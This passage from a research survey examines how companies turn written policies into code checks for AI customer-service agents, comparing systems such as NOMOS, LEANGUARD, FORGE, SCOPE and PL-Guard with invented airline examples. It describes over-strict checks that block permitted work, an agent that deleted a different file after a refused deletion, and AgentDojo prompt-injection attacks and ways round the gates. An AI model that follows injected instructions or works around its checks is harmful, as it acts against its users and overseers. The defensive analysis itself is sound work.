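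Checks can make an agent less reliable if they block actions the policy allows. In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) gave three other models the kind of model-written checks that Zwerdling and colleagues had developed. The share of 50 airline tasks that the agent completed in all four attempts rose from 46% to 52% with GPT 5.4, but fell from 72% to 58% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 48% to 44% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kang and colleagues blame the declines on checks that stopped permitted changes to bookings.

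### What the 0% means

With checks in place, the share of runs that broke an enforceable requirement was 0% on every benchmark. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this is true by construction, because the same code decides what counts as a violation and blocks it. The guarantee is still useful if the code matches the policy and works from accurate information. But if a mistake in a check lets a violation through, that violation also goes uncounted. A later section covers such mistakes.

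Some of the checks also rely on information from the agent. To confirm that a ticket belongs to the customer, the cancellation tool takes the customer's ID from the agent and compares it with the one on the ticket. If a customer has convinced the agent that he is the ticket's owner, the agent may supply the owner's ID, and the check will pass. The airline can prevent this by taking the ID from the authenticated session instead.

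Hong and colleagues did not separately measure violations of the requirements that code can't enforce. The closest measure is CAR-bench's policy-following score, which comes partly from an AI judge and rose from 0.83 to 0.97 with checks. But code can enforce all but one of CAR-bench's 18 requirements, so the score is a poor guide to policies with many clauses like D and E.

Sankar and colleagues tried to measure what gets past the checks by having an AI judge compare the agents' actions with the written policy. The judge flagged 9.7% of conversations when there were no checks, 5.6% when checks refused actions without giving a reason, and 6.5% when they gave one. None of the conversations flagged under the checks contained an action that broke a coded rule. The researchers examined 88 of them and found that some involved requirements nobody had coded, while others were errors by the judge,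 which had ignored records showing that an action was allowed. *NOMOS* (2026), which describes another system for turning policies into checks, reports a similar mixture. Its AI judge flagged 14 changes that had passed every check, for instance because a price had not been recalculated, but it also made mistakes about rules that the code had applied correctly.

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) gives a much larger estimate. The three work at Sondera, the company whose policy software they tested. They used language models to turn the same medical policy into a broader set of rules, then replayed the runs in which Hong and colleagues had recorded no violations. The new rules blocked 55.7% of the ordinary runs and 85.7% of those with a manipulative user.

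Mondl and colleagues treat these blocks as violations of the rest of the policy, but it seems more likely that the rules were too strict or lacked information they needed. Among the ordinary runs, the rules blocked 85 of the 86 in which the agent tried to change a record, and it seems unlikely that the agent broke the policy almost every time.

Human reviewers also often disagree about whether an agent complied with a policy. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), human annotators agreed only 65% to 74% of the time on τ²-Bench conversations. The automatic evaluators scored between 0.595 and 0.672 for agreement with the human labels. Calling every conversation compliant would have scored higher, at 0.688.

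### How firm the 74% is

The three policies are not representative of what companies write, because Hong and colleagues could only analyse policies already stated as checkable rules, and few of the benchmarks they reviewed had one. A company whose policy tells staff to "use good judgement with upset customers" should expect code to enforce a smaller share of its requirements. The medical policy, however, lowers the overall share. Without it, code could enforce 59 of 69 requirements, or 86%. Since a language model wrote that policy, it is hard to know whether code could also enforce 60% of a hospital's own rules.

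The authors classified the requirements themselves and discussed borderline cases until they agreed. They call the result a conservative lower bound, because their list of six checks may be incomplete and a better programmer might enforce more. Those reasons are fair, but the count could also be too high. Of the 34 medical requirements they labelled enforceable, they wrote checks for 23, and the benchmark already enforced one. The other ten needed medical knowledge the authors lacked, such as the correct dosage units for particular drugs. If only working checks count, the total is 83 of 126, or 66%.

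A clause can also count as "enforceable" without having a mechanical form, which requires the code to permit exactly the same actions as the clause. Suppose the airline's policy says that a customer must agree before the agent cancels a ticket. Code can require her to press a button, but if she only types "yes, go ahead" in the chat, she has met the written clause and not the coded one. Most companies would accept this stricter rule. Two of the 45 coded rules in the software that Sankar and colleagues built are stricter than the written policy, and those two accounted for 164 of the 1,702 calls the software stopped.

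### Other counts of enforceable clauses

Kang and colleagues reviewed the same τ²-Bench airline policy and reached a far lower figure. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) counted conditions in the EU's AI Act and in guidance from FINRA, which regulates US brokers. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied software projects' instruction files for AI coding agents.

| Count | What they counted | Test they applied | Share that passed |
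|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Requirements in the airline policy | Any of six kinds of check could enforce it | 42 of 51 (82%) |
| Kang and colleagues | Requirements in the same policy | The details of the tool call are enough to decide | 14 of 43 (33%) |
| Rhodes | Single conditions in regulatory text | A fixed procedure gives the exact answer | 153 of 231 (66%) |
| Rhodes | Whole FINRA rules | A fixed procedure settles the rule | 20 of 53 (38%) |
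| Zheng and colleagues | Instructions to coding agents | Software can observe whether the agent complied | 83% of 1,361 |

Most of the gap between the two airline counts comes from what the code is allowed to read. Kang and colleagues let it read only the tool call, so the rule against cancelling a flight already flown fails their test because the flight's status is in the database. According to their labels, ten of the 29 requirements that fail need only a database lookup. Counting those as enforceable brings the total to 24 of 43, or 56%.

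The other 19 policies depend on the conversation, but code can enforce three of them using Hong and colleagues' methods. A confirmation button can replace an explicit "yes" before each change, a format check can limit the agent to one tool call at a time, and a template can supply the fixed message for handing a customer to a human. This brings the number of policies that code can enforce to 27 of 43, or 63%.

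The rest of the gap probably comes from how each team divided the text and from debatable labels. For example, Kang and colleagues classed a ban on offering compensation "for any other reason" as a rule that can be checked from the tool call alone, although the customer gives her reason in the conversation. Each team's count also suits its own argument. Kang and colleagues were presenting an AI judge that reads the whole conversation, while Hong and colleagues were arguing for ordinary code.

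Rhodes's two figures differ because a whole rule usually contains several conditions, and a single one that needs judgement is enough to keep code from settling the rule. If two thirds of conditions are checkable and a rule has three independent conditions, code can settle only

(2/3)³ ≈ 30%

of such rules. The comparison is rough, because a language model labelled the single conditions and one person labelled the whole rules.

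The classification of mixed rules can change the count even more. Rhodes also examined 73 conditions from the rules of a working credit agent and classed 49 of them, or 67%, as checkable by code. Another 20 were marked for grading by both code and judgement, and Rhodes counted them as needing judgement. Counting them as checkable would raise the share to 95%.

The high figure for coding agents covers all rules that software can observe, most of which can't be put straight into code as written. For example, "Run the full test suite before committing" doesn't specify which command runs the tests. Only 26.4% of the observable rules, or about 22% of all the rules, name everything a check would need. An airline has less of this problem because its policy mostly refers to bookings, fares and customers already in a database. Coding rules also depend on earlier events more often. Zheng and colleagues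 found that 16% of them do, whereas only 5 of Hong and colleagues' 126 requirements needed temporal logic or information-flow control.

### Share of clauses and share of losses

All these figures count clauses, but clauses differ in how often agents break them and in what each violation costs. An invented airline policy, for example, has 100 clauses, and code can enforce 74 of them. Before the airline adds any checks, violations cost $100 a month for each of 98 clauses. Clauses D and E cost more, because each month the assistant makes 300 unrequested offers of $50, which cost $15,000, and false hardship claims cost the $5,000 calculated earlier.

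| | Clauses | Monthly loss before checks |
|---|---|---|
| Code can enforce | 74 | $7,400 |
| Clause D | 1 | $15,000 |
| Clause E | 1 | $5,000 |
| Other clauses that need judgement | 24 | $2,400 |
| Total | 100 | $29,800 |

Even if the checks work perfectly, they prevent $7,400 of the $29,800, or 25%. The 26 clauses that need judgement account for the other 75%, nearly all of it from two clauses.

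The share of the loss that code prevents can also be larger than the share of clauses it can enforce. Suppose the airline has been leaving out the authentication check in clause C, as Meta left out its comparison of email addresses, and stolen accounts cost it $200,000 a month. Code can still enforce 74 of the 100 clauses, but the checks now prevent about 90% of the loss.

We can't tell from the trial results which case is more typical, because benchmarks don't measure what a violation would cost a business. The number of violations also depends on what counts as one. Hong and colleagues counted every run in which a call would have triggered a check, which was 20% of GPT-5's runs on τ²-Bench. Sankar and colleagues counted only forbidden calls that ran and changed a record, and 28 of 1,390 conversations without checks (2%) had at least one. They also used different models and a wider range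 of tasks, so the definition may not explain the whole difference. The airline would have to estimate the loss for each clause of its own policy from how often violations happen and what they cost.

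## Errors made when written policies are turned into code

Those estimates assume that every check matches its clause. Code always gives the same verdict on the same facts, but that verdict can be wrong every time. Suppose a programmer writes the check for clause B to compare each refund with 50 and forgets to convert currencies. A customer in London asks for £45, or about $60, and the check lets the refund through without a manager. It will do the same for every similar refund until somebody notices.

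A consistent error like this is at least easy to find and repair, since a single test with a refund in pounds exposes it and correcting the code removes it. Until the code is corrected, any customer who discovers the error can exploit it repeatedly. A clause that code can enforce therefore still carries some residual risk, which the 74% count in the previous section leaves out.

### Four ways a check can fail

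| Error | Example at the airline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Nobody writes a check for clause B | Refunds of any size go out without a manager |
| Mistranslation | The check for clause A blocks a refund if the customer has taken any flight in the booking | The woman who flew out on Monday can't get $130 back for Friday's flight |
| Wrong fact | A slow data feed still lists Monday's flight as "scheduled" | She gets a refund for a flight she has taken |
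| Bypass | A programmer adds a voucher tool and forgets to connect it to the checks | The assistant can issue vouchers against the policy |

Rewriting the rules can fix an omission or a mistranslation, but not a wrong fact or a bypass. Correcting wrong facts requires better records, and to prevent bypasses, every route by which the assistant can act must be checked.

Omissions and bypasses produce only misses, while the other two errors can also produce false blocks. Misses are harder to discover because customers will probably complain about being wrongly denied a refund but not about being wrongly given one.

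### Compiling a policy into rules

The system that *NOMOS* describes comes from the company Corners. It turns a written policy into a gate, which is code that stands between an agent and its tools. The process has four steps:

1. Ordinary code splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model reads each clause and proposes candidate rules. Each candidate names a condition and the tools it applies to. The model does this five times, because its answers vary.
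3. Ordinary code compares each candidate with the descriptions of the tools, and repairs or rejects the ones that could not work. It then merges duplicates and drops candidates that too few of the five attempts produced.
4. Ordinary code saves the remaining rules, each with the policy sentence it came from, and the gate loads them.

After that, no language model takes part in a decision. The gate takes its facts from tool call results and the user's own messages, and ignores the agent's claims. If an agent is tricked into claiming that "the user has approved this transfer", the claim doesn't affect the gate's decision.

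In the second step, the model must pick each condition from a fixed list of 34 that people wrote beforehand for three customer-service domains. In an earlier version, the model wrote conditions freely, and some rules came out reversed and blocked what the policy allowed. The researchers saw no more reversed rules once the model could only choose a condition and ordinary code set which way round the rule worked. A mismatched condition can still reverse a rule, as an example below shows.

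The third step exists because many candidates could not have worked. For example, a retail policy requires the agent to authenticate each customer at the start of the conversation by looking up the customer's email address or name and postcode. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that perform the lookup, until the customer had authenticated. No customer could have authenticated, so every conversation would have stalled.

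Finding this fault doesn't require any understanding of the policy. For each condition *p*, the researchers had listed the tools *E*(*p*) that can satisfy it. If a rule blocks the set of tools *T* until *p* holds, the repaired rule blocks only

*T*′ = *T* − *E*(*p*).

The two lookup tools drop out, and the rest of the rule stays in force.

Another faulty rule came from the airline policy, which requires the customer's explicit "yes" before any change to a booking. The model applied this requirement to eight tools that only look things up or do calculations, so a customer would have had to approve a check on whether her flight was on time. The fix limits confirmation rules to tools that change records.

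| | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate rules | 79 | 53 |
| Repaired or rejected because they could not work properly | 29 (37%) | 7 (13%) |
| Rules in the finished gate | 10 | 5 |

Most of the other candidates were duplicates from the five attempts. To test the third step, the researchers generated a fresh set of candidates without it. In that set, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not function. A larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes. It produced an authentication rule for the airline, which had no authentication tools, so the rule would have blocked every call the agent made.

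A rule that never blocks anything can go unnoticed for much longer than faults like these, which would show up with the first customer. The researchers found several such rules when they tried the system on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads. One condition checks a field called "recipient" for names the user never mentioned, but the compiler attached it to email tools whose field is called "recipients". Because those tools had no "recipient" field to check, the rule let every email through. In a set of office tasks, five of the gate's six links between a rule and its tools had this kind of fault, and attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time, about as often as with no gate (7.3%). The researchers then added a check that compares field names.

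### A rule that works and is still wrong

These checks establish that a rule can run with the available tools, but they don't compare it with the policy, so they can't detect a rule that runs correctly but has the wrong meaning. For example, a telecom policy requires agents to make sure a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The model turned this into a rule that passed every check in the third step but banned payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one.

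The researchers caught the reversed rule by testing the new rules on recorded conversations in which an agent had completed its task without the gate. They counted how many of the agent's calls the rules would have blocked. The reversed rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests. The system flags a rule for repair if it would block at least 90% of the calls to a tool in these conversations.

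This method is an easy way to find gross reversals, since most companies that already run an agent have recordings. It is much less useful for finding smaller mistakes. The airline policy states that basic economy flights cannot be modified, and the model turned this into a rule that blocks any use of the booking-change tool on a basic economy ticket. But the policy lets these passengers pay for a better cabin if they keep the same flights, and the agent uses the same tool to make that change. The rule therefore blocked permitted upgrades, but it did not come close enough to the 90% line for anyone to notice.

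### Violations that remained

To measure violations, the researchers wrote separate reference rules by hand, 16 for the airline and 11 for the retailer, and applied them to every call that changed a record.

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that changed a record | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Calls that broke a reference rule | 234 | 3 | 188 | 40 |
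| Share | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |

The agent ran on a small model, and a stronger one would probably break fewer rules without a gate. The starting figures also depend on how strictly one reads the policy. Most blocked calls were changes without proper confirmation, and the reference rules require a separate "yes" for each change. If one "yes" can cover several changes that the agent announces together, the airline figure falls from 36.8% to 2.6% and the retail figure from 13.6% to 5.3%.

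The airline agent made only a third as many changes with the gate, and doing less can lower an agent's violation rate. But the share of airline conversations in which it completed the task without breaking a reference rule rose from 32.4% to 47.6%. In retail the share rose from 41.0% to 47.8%, although that gain almost disappears under the more lenient reading of the confirmation rule.

The three remaining airline violations were all mistakes in baggage charges. In retail, 21 of the 40 violations came from two requirements that the compiler never turned into rules. One restricts which card may receive a refund, and the other forbids exchanging an item for an identical one. Another 5 occurred because the compiler also left out a requirement to look up an order first. In 13 cases the confirmation rule existed, but the compiler had not attached it to the tool that changes a customer's address.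 In the last case, which is unexplained, the gate let through a call that the same rules blocked on replay.

The retail figure rose from 3.3% to 6.9% after an audit found that the reference rules had missed violations of the two requirements on refunds and exchanges, and the researchers added rules for them. The gate had already been letting those calls through. Violations of any requirement missing from both sets of rules still go uncounted. The compiler had proposed rules from only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy.

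The reference rules also repeated the basic economy mistake, so their agreement with the compiled rules does not show that a refusal was right. When the researchers compared the two sets of rules on calls from the runs without a gate, the reference rules agreed with all 228 refusals in the airline domain. At least four refusals in a smaller sample were wrong, however, and were found only because an AI judge reviewed that sample against the full policy. The judge itself had the facts wrong in 30 of its 77 disagreements with the reference rules.

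### Permitted work that the gate blocked

On the airline and retail tasks, the gate did not significantly reduce the share that agents completed. AgentDojo gave a very different result in some settings:

| Setting | Attacks that succeeded, no gate | Attacks that succeeded, gate | Ordinary tasks completed, no gate | Ordinary tasks completed, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
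| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Slack, a workplace chat service | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |

Most of the lost work results from the gate's rule that an agent may send messages or open links only if the user named the person, channel or address. In Slack, a user might ask for a summary of an article that a colleague posted. The link is in the colleague's message, not the user's request, so the gate cannot distinguish it from an attacker's link. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The account number appears only in the file, so the gate blocks the genuine payment along with the attacker's.

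Part of the Slack loss came from repairing the rule that had never blocked anything. The compiler had no exact replacement for the misnamed field, so it used a broader condition that covers every kind of target. Successful attacks fell from 14.3% to zero, but completed tasks also fell, from 57.1% to 14.3%, which a company that counted only attacks would miss.

AgentDojo has no written policies, so the researchers wrote their own, and they revised the banking policy after seeing how it hurt results in runs without attacks. The banking results may therefore make the gate look better than it is. The Slack policy shows more clearly what happens when a rule for payments is applied to work that consists mainly of acting on other people's messages.

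Four of the five successful attacks in the travel tests involved no tool call. The attacker wanted the agent to recommend a particular hotel, and the agent did so in its reply. The gate only receives tool calls, so it cannot enforce policies on what an agent may tell customers. Sending replies through the gate would not be enough, because the conditions on its list compare fields and records, while whether a sentence recommends a hotel depends on its meaning.

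### Generated tests

Zwerdling and colleagues test their code. A language model first links passages of the policy to the tools they govern and writes sample requests that comply with or violate each passage, which the system turns into tests. A model then writes the checking code and revises it until the code passes every test or the attempts run out. In the airline experiment described earlier, the finished checks raised the share of successful attempts from 45.0% to 68.5%.

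The researchers also wrote 61 tests for the code by hand. Code from the best model, GPT-4.1, passed 82% of them on average when people had linked the passages to the tools, and 75% when a model had done the linking. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably score higher.

Passing the generated tests shows only that the code gives the expected verdict on the samples. The model that did the linking found 77% of the relevant passages. A passage it misses produces no samples, tests or code, so the code can pass every test with a clause missing. At the 77% rate, about 57 of an airline's 74 enforceable clauses would reach the code. The linking also became less accurate when the researchers added irrelevant rules to the policy, which is a concern for any company with a long manual.

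Misreadings can also go undetected. If the model misreads the policy as barring basic economy passengers from ever changing cabin, it will write a sample that labels an upgrade a violation, and the test will then fail any code that correctly allows the upgrade.

### Datalog rules and review

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* describes FORGE, a system that states policies in Datalog, a language for drawing conclusions from a database of facts. One rule blocks an action that would send data containing a secret outside the company if an untrusted document influenced the action. FORGE records which messages and documents the agent had read before each action, so it can apply such a rule even when the influence passed through several steps.

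People can write the Datalog rules themselves or have a language model translate them from English. The translation is not guaranteed to be correct, so FORGE adds two checks before anyone uses the rules. A coverage check looks for requirements that no rule represents, and a faithfulness check looks for rules that the text does not support. Software can also search for contradictions and redundant rules. These are sensible things to check for, but as *NOMOS* points out, FORGE's developers do not report how often their analyses find a defect.

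Average task success across three leading models from late 2025 and early 2026 rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. In a separate test, a group of agents had to get approval before using a drug database. Without FORGE, 40 unapproved requests reached the database in 15 runs. With FORGE, the agents still made 40 such requests, but all of them were blocked. Neither result measures how accurately the rules express the written policy.

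FORGE guarantees that an action will not run if the rules deny it, provided that FORGE intercepts every relevant action and receives accurate facts. It covers several popular agent frameworks and two common libraries for web requests, but an agent's code can bypass it by opening a network connection some other way.

Accurate facts are also hard to ensure, even in a system that ignores all the agent's claims. In one AgentDojo run with the gate from *NOMOS*, a user asked the agent to delete file 11. The gate refused, and the agent deleted file 1 instead. The gate allowed this because the number 1 appeared in the user's request, where it only numbered an item in a list. An attacker might also be able to create a misleading fact. The banking rules permit payments to anyone in the account's transaction history, so a stranger who sends the customer a small sum might become an approved recipient.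 The researchers raise this possibility but did not test it.

### Machine-checked proofs

LEANGUARD, the software that Sankar and colleagues built, goes furthest towards mathematical certainty. They wrote it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A policy consists of permits, requirements and prohibitions, and the software decides on each call as follows:

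allow ⇔ (at least one permit holds) and (every requirement holds) and (no prohibition holds) and (no relevant rule produces an error).

Under the last condition, a missing record leads to a refusal. Without it, a rule such as "block if the order is closed" might let a call through because the order's status was missing.

The researchers also wrote a separate mathematical definition of what each rule means, including rules about time, such as "the agent has looked up this order before". They then proved that the running code agrees with the definition for every possible policy and every possible history. Tests could not establish this, because there are infinitely many histories. The proof rules out, for example, a bug that makes the software accept one customer's earlier confirmation as another's when the rule requires the customer to be the same.

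In the customer-service trials, agents made at least 33 forbidden changes without LEANGUARD and none with it. A change counted as forbidden if it broke the 45 rules in Lean, which a language model drafted and people corrected. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs do not catch mistakes made in writing those rules. If a reviewer had left out the $50 limit in clause B, the proof would still be valid, but the software would apply the policy without that limit.

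The proof also assumes that the facts supplied to it are true. In the trials, a language model simulated the screen on which customers confirm a change. It sometimes produced an incorrect confirmation, and LEANGUARD then applied its rules correctly to an event that had not happened.

The software can also search for a permitted version of a blocked call and prove that the rules allow it. The researchers tried this afterwards on 252 calls that LEANGUARD had blocked because of a wrong value, such as the wrong card for a refund. The software found a permitted alternative for 88 of them, typically in two thousandths of a second. Most of these alternatives sent a refund to the original payment method. The proof shows that the policy allows the new call, but a customer who has closed her old account may not want the refund sent there.

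### Reporting what the compiler could not translate

A compiler can reduce the danger of omissions by accounting for every clause, including those it can't translate. The compiler in *NOMOS* records each candidate it repairs or rejects, but if the model proposes nothing for a clause, there is no candidate to record. *NOMOS* notes that such a clause goes unenforced without warning. It would be safer for the compiler to label the clause "unsupported", so that somebody has to decide whether to write a new condition, assign an AI judge or accept the risk. For the airline, clauses D and E should both get this label.

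The label would not help if the model picked a condition that only roughly fits. One travel policy lets the agent create a calendar event only if the user asked for that event. The compiler chose a condition that is met if the user asked for any change at all, although another condition on its list would have checked the event's title. Because a user had asked the agent to send an email, the gate let an attacker's instructions add a hotel booking to the calendar. A compiler that reports unsupported clauses would have to detect that the condition was too weak, which again requires reading the clause correctly.

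### What the author of the policy meant

A proof can only connect formal statements, such as a program and a mathematical definition, so it can't show that code matches a policy written in English. A person or a language model has to decide whether a formal rule means the same as an English sentence, and either can misread the sentence. Testing has the same limit, because somebody has to decide the right answer to each test.

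A second translation is a useful check only if its mistakes differ from those of the first. The model and the researchers made the same mistake with the basic economy rule. Both took "cannot be modified" at face value and overlooked the exception for cabins. Handwritten rules are not a reliable standard in other respects either. Agents completed 42.8% of airline tasks when the gate used the researchers' handwritten rules and 47.6% when it used the compiled ones.

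The person who wrote the policy is in the best position to spot a misreading, but probably can't read Datalog or Lean. That person can more easily check specific cases, each shown with the verdict the code would give. The cases are chosen so that a small change in the wording would change the verdict. For example, a passenger with a basic economy ticket might want to keep her flights and pay for a better seat. If the code would refuse her request, the policy writer can see at once that it shouldn't.

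## Partial substitutes for judgement: narrower rules, split questions and hard limits

Reviewing sample cases with the policy's author can correct a mechanical rule only if a correct one exists, and no mechanical rule matches clauses D and E exactly. The airline can still rely less on an AI judge for these clauses by using a cruder rule, splitting the judgement into smaller questions, or limiting the harm a wrong judgement can do.

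### A keyword in place of an explicit request

For clause D, Hong and colleagues suggest a proxy rule that blocks the compensation tools until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". They call this rule weaker than the clause but more precise, and treat the choice as a trade-off between implementation cost and residual risk.

Taken literally, the rule would block nearly everybody, because few people send a message consisting of that one word. A more workable version looks for the word anywhere in the customer's messages. Suppose that in one month the assistant proposes a $50 credit in 1,000 conversations, and that in 300 of them the customer has not asked for one, as in the earlier estimate. With invented figures, the rule might divide them like this:

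| | Customer used the word | Customer did not use it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitly asked | 280 allowed | 420 false blocks | 700 |
| Did not ask | 15 misses | 285 blocked | 300 |
| Total | 295 | 705 | 1,000 |

The rule misses customers who wrote something like "I'm not after compensation, I just want to know what happened", and it wrongly blocks credits for people who asked for a voucher or "some money back". It cuts unrequested credits from $15,000 to $750 but also withholds $21,000 in credits that the policy allows, so it is only partly right to call the rule "weaker" than the clause.

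Whether this is a good bargain depends on what a false block costs. The rule prevents 285 violations worth $14,250 and adds 420 false blocks, so it is worthwhile only if each false block costs the airline less than

$14,250 / 420 ≈ $34.

Making a customer ask twice may cost a few dollars in staff time, but losing her next flight booking to a competitor costs much more.

The counts change once customers learn the rule. Suppose a travel forum publishes the keyword. The next month, 630 of the 700 customers who would have asked anyway use it, and so do 200 of the 300 who would otherwise only have complained. Those 200 have now explicitly asked, so clause D permits their credits.

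| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who explicitly asked | 700 | 900 |
| False blocks | 420 | 70 |
| Misses | 15 | 5 |
| Credits paid | $14,750 | $41,750 |

Both kinds of error have fallen, but the airline pays nearly three times as much. If the clause was meant to avoid paying people who would have accepted an apology, the keyword defeats that purpose without anyone breaking the clause. Under clause E, the same behaviour would produce misses, because a forged hospital letter doesn't make anyone's hardship genuine.

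The assistant might also reveal the keyword. In the earlier trials, explanations helped agents recover from blocked calls. Here, the same kind of explanation could lead the assistant to tell a customer to type "compensation", which is effectively an unrequested offer. The rule would not stop this because it covers tools, not replies.

### Stricter rules, buttons and fixed replies

A stricter rule permits only actions that the clause also permits, so it can cause false blocks but not misses. For example, the airline could remove the compensation tools from the assistant and have customers claim through a form on its website. A stricter rule makes sense when a miss does much more harm than a false block and customers have another way to get what the policy allows.

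In an example from Hong and colleagues, a company requires its agent to collect a customer's details before the details of the trip. The company could split booking into two stages, with a separate agent for each, so that the second can't start until the first is finished. This requires rebuilding the assistant, and a customer who begins with her destination may have to repeat it.

A confirmation screen works well when the decision depends on what the customer wants, such as whether to cancel her ticket. It doesn't suit clause D, because asking whether she wants compensation is an unrequested offer. A "make a claim" link in every chat would be better, if the airline decides that a permanent link doesn't count as an offer. A confirmation screen adds nothing for clause E, because the customer would only be confirming her own story.

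Fixed replies are useful when the violation is in the wording and code can determine when to show the approved text. After blocking a credit, the software can display a standard apology instead of the model's reply. It can't do this for every reply that hints at money, because a pattern that finds "$50" will miss "we'll make it up to you", and recognising that as a hint takes judgement.

### Splitting a policy into smaller questions

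Some systems keep the judgement but divide it into parts. Mazza and Levi (2026), in *SCOPE*, describe a method of turning a written policy into a program with three components:

- Predicates are narrow questions with a fixed set of answers, usually yes or no, which a small language model answers.
- Extractors are ordinary functions that take exact values or passages from the text, such as a word count.
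- Python code decides which question to ask about which passage and combines the answers into a verdict.

One of their test policies could easily belong to an airline. A support agent must pass a customer to a human if she has raised the same unresolved problem at least three times, and not otherwise. A model that applies the whole policy at once has to compare the messages, keep count and check the agent's response. If the policy is split, the model can judge only whether two messages raise the same problem, and code can do the counting.

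SCOPE builds the program by trial and error. It starts with the whole policy as a single question and tests it on 39 to 103 human-labelled examples. A strong model, Claude Opus 4.8, traces each wrong verdict to a question or a piece of code and rewrites that part. It also invents new examples on which the program is likely to misapply the policy. A separate run of the same model labels each new example without seeing the intended answer, and SCOPE keeps the example only if the label matches that answer. After at most eight rounds, SCOPE returns the version that did best on the human-labelled examples.

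The small model answers the questions throughout this process, so SCOPE can reword or split any that are too hard for the model. Without the invented examples, accuracy fell by about four to six points on three of the four test tasks and did not change on the other.

The table compares GPT-5.4 nano, the weakest model in the main tests, with GPT-5.5, a much more expensive one. The first three rows give accuracy in per cent, and the last gives the average overlap between the items the system chose and the correct ones.

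| Task | Test items | GPT-5.4 nano, whole policy | GPT-5.4 nano, SCOPE program | GPT-5.5, whole policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit an automated critic of fitness messages | 71 | 60 | 85 | 94 |
| Check whether an agent escalated correctly | 286 | 56 | 82 | 89 |
| Check a plan within a long agent record | 81 | 59 | 87 | 89 |
| Identify the screen items a user means | 124 | 38 | 78 | 82 |

Splitting closed most of the gap between the two models. But the test sets are small. With 71 items, an accuracy of 85% has a margin of error of about eight points either way, and the two-point difference on plans could easily be chance. A competing method that also searches for programs scored 86% on escalation, better than SCOPE, though that method could have the model reason before answering.

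A checklist alone did not produce these gains. CheckEval, an earlier method, turns a policy into yes-or-no questions and scores the share of "yes" answers. With GPT-5.4 nano, it reached 58% on escalation and 54% on plans, about the same as asking the model to apply the whole policy. A share of "yes" answers is a poor fit for a rule that depends on counting to three. Splitting the policy is also less necessary with stronger models. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, one SCOPE search on the fitness task ended with a single question and 93% accuracy.

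Mazza and Levi estimate that a verdict from a finished program costs 9 to 47 times less than one from Gemini 3.1 Pro applying the whole policy, because cheap models can run the program. The estimate excludes the one-off cost of building the program.

The programs also gave more consistent answers. Over five runs on the screen-item task, two inexpensive models running a SCOPE program changed their answer at least once on 5% to 7% of items, compared with 26% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 37% for GPT-5.5. This consistency would help a company that has to explain why two customers with the same complaint got different answers. But the result comes from one task, and splitting the question may not fully explain it, because the inexpensive models ran without step-by-step reasoning, a setting Mazza and Levi chose partly to keep answers stable.

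A judge that gives steady answers may still be easy to fool. The stability test repeats the same input, whereas an attacker keeps changing the input until one version works. A very stable judge may even help the attacker, because a hardship story that succeeds on Monday will probably succeed again on Tuesday. SCOPE's invented examples are meant to find places where the program doesn't match the policy, so they don't test whether text can manipulate the model either.

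### The judgement that remains in each question

Suppose the airline splits clause D. Code checks that the customer's message came before the offer, and a model decides whether the customer is asking for something and whether that something is money or credit. The woman who asked whether the airline could "do anything" about her late flight is still a borderline case. But the airline can now see which question is hard to answer and add a ruling to it, for example that "can you do anything" counts as a request.

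Splitting also creates more opportunities for error. If a verdict depends on five answers, each is right 97% of the time, and the errors are independent, then all five are right only

0.97⁵ ≈ 86%

of the time. Some wrong answers won't change the verdict, so this overstates the problem. Still, the narrow questions must be considerably easier than the original one for splitting to pay off.

A person or model must also read the policy correctly. Mazza and Levi acknowledge that a SCOPE program is only as correct as the strong model's reading. The same model writes and labels the invented examples, so it can make the same mistake twice, much as the compiler and the researchers both misread the basic economy rule.

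A yes-or-no answer also hides how unsure the model was. Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PL-Guard*, keep that information by using probabilities. For each narrow question, their software looks at how likely the model is to write "True" or "False" next. If those probabilities are *q*ₜ and *q*f, the software calculates

*p* = *q*ₜ / (*q*ₜ + *q*f).

Rules in ProbLog, a programming language for logic with uncertain facts, then combine the probabilities. For the woman with the late flight, the model might give a probability of 0.6 that she is asking for something and 0.7 that she wants money. If the rule requires both and treats them as independent, the probability of both is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. With a threshold of 0.5, the software would withhold the credit. If it had first rounded each answer to "yes", it would have given the credit. The result is only as reliable as the model's probabilities,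 and answers it rates at 0.6 may not be right six times in ten.

Chatterji and colleagues tested PL-Guard on the safety of chat replies, not on business policies. They used 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones, many of which look harmful. They compared PL-Guard with an ordinary AI judge running on the same model, and another language model graded the final replies.

| | Harmful prompts that got harmful help | Harmless prompts refused |
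|---|---|---|
| AI judge | 12 of 200 (6.0%) | 13 of 250 (5.2%) |
| PL-Guard | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 36 of 250 (14.4%) |

PL-Guard avoided 11 misses but added 23 false blocks. The researchers consider misses more serious, which is reasonable for dangerous instructions but may not be for $50 credits. A plain judge with stricter instructions might have made a similar trade. Increasing the predicates from 4 to 16 reduced both kinds of error, but going to 24 brought no further improvement. PL-Guard and the judge each took roughly 30 seconds per prompt.

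### Putting the judge inside a formal policy

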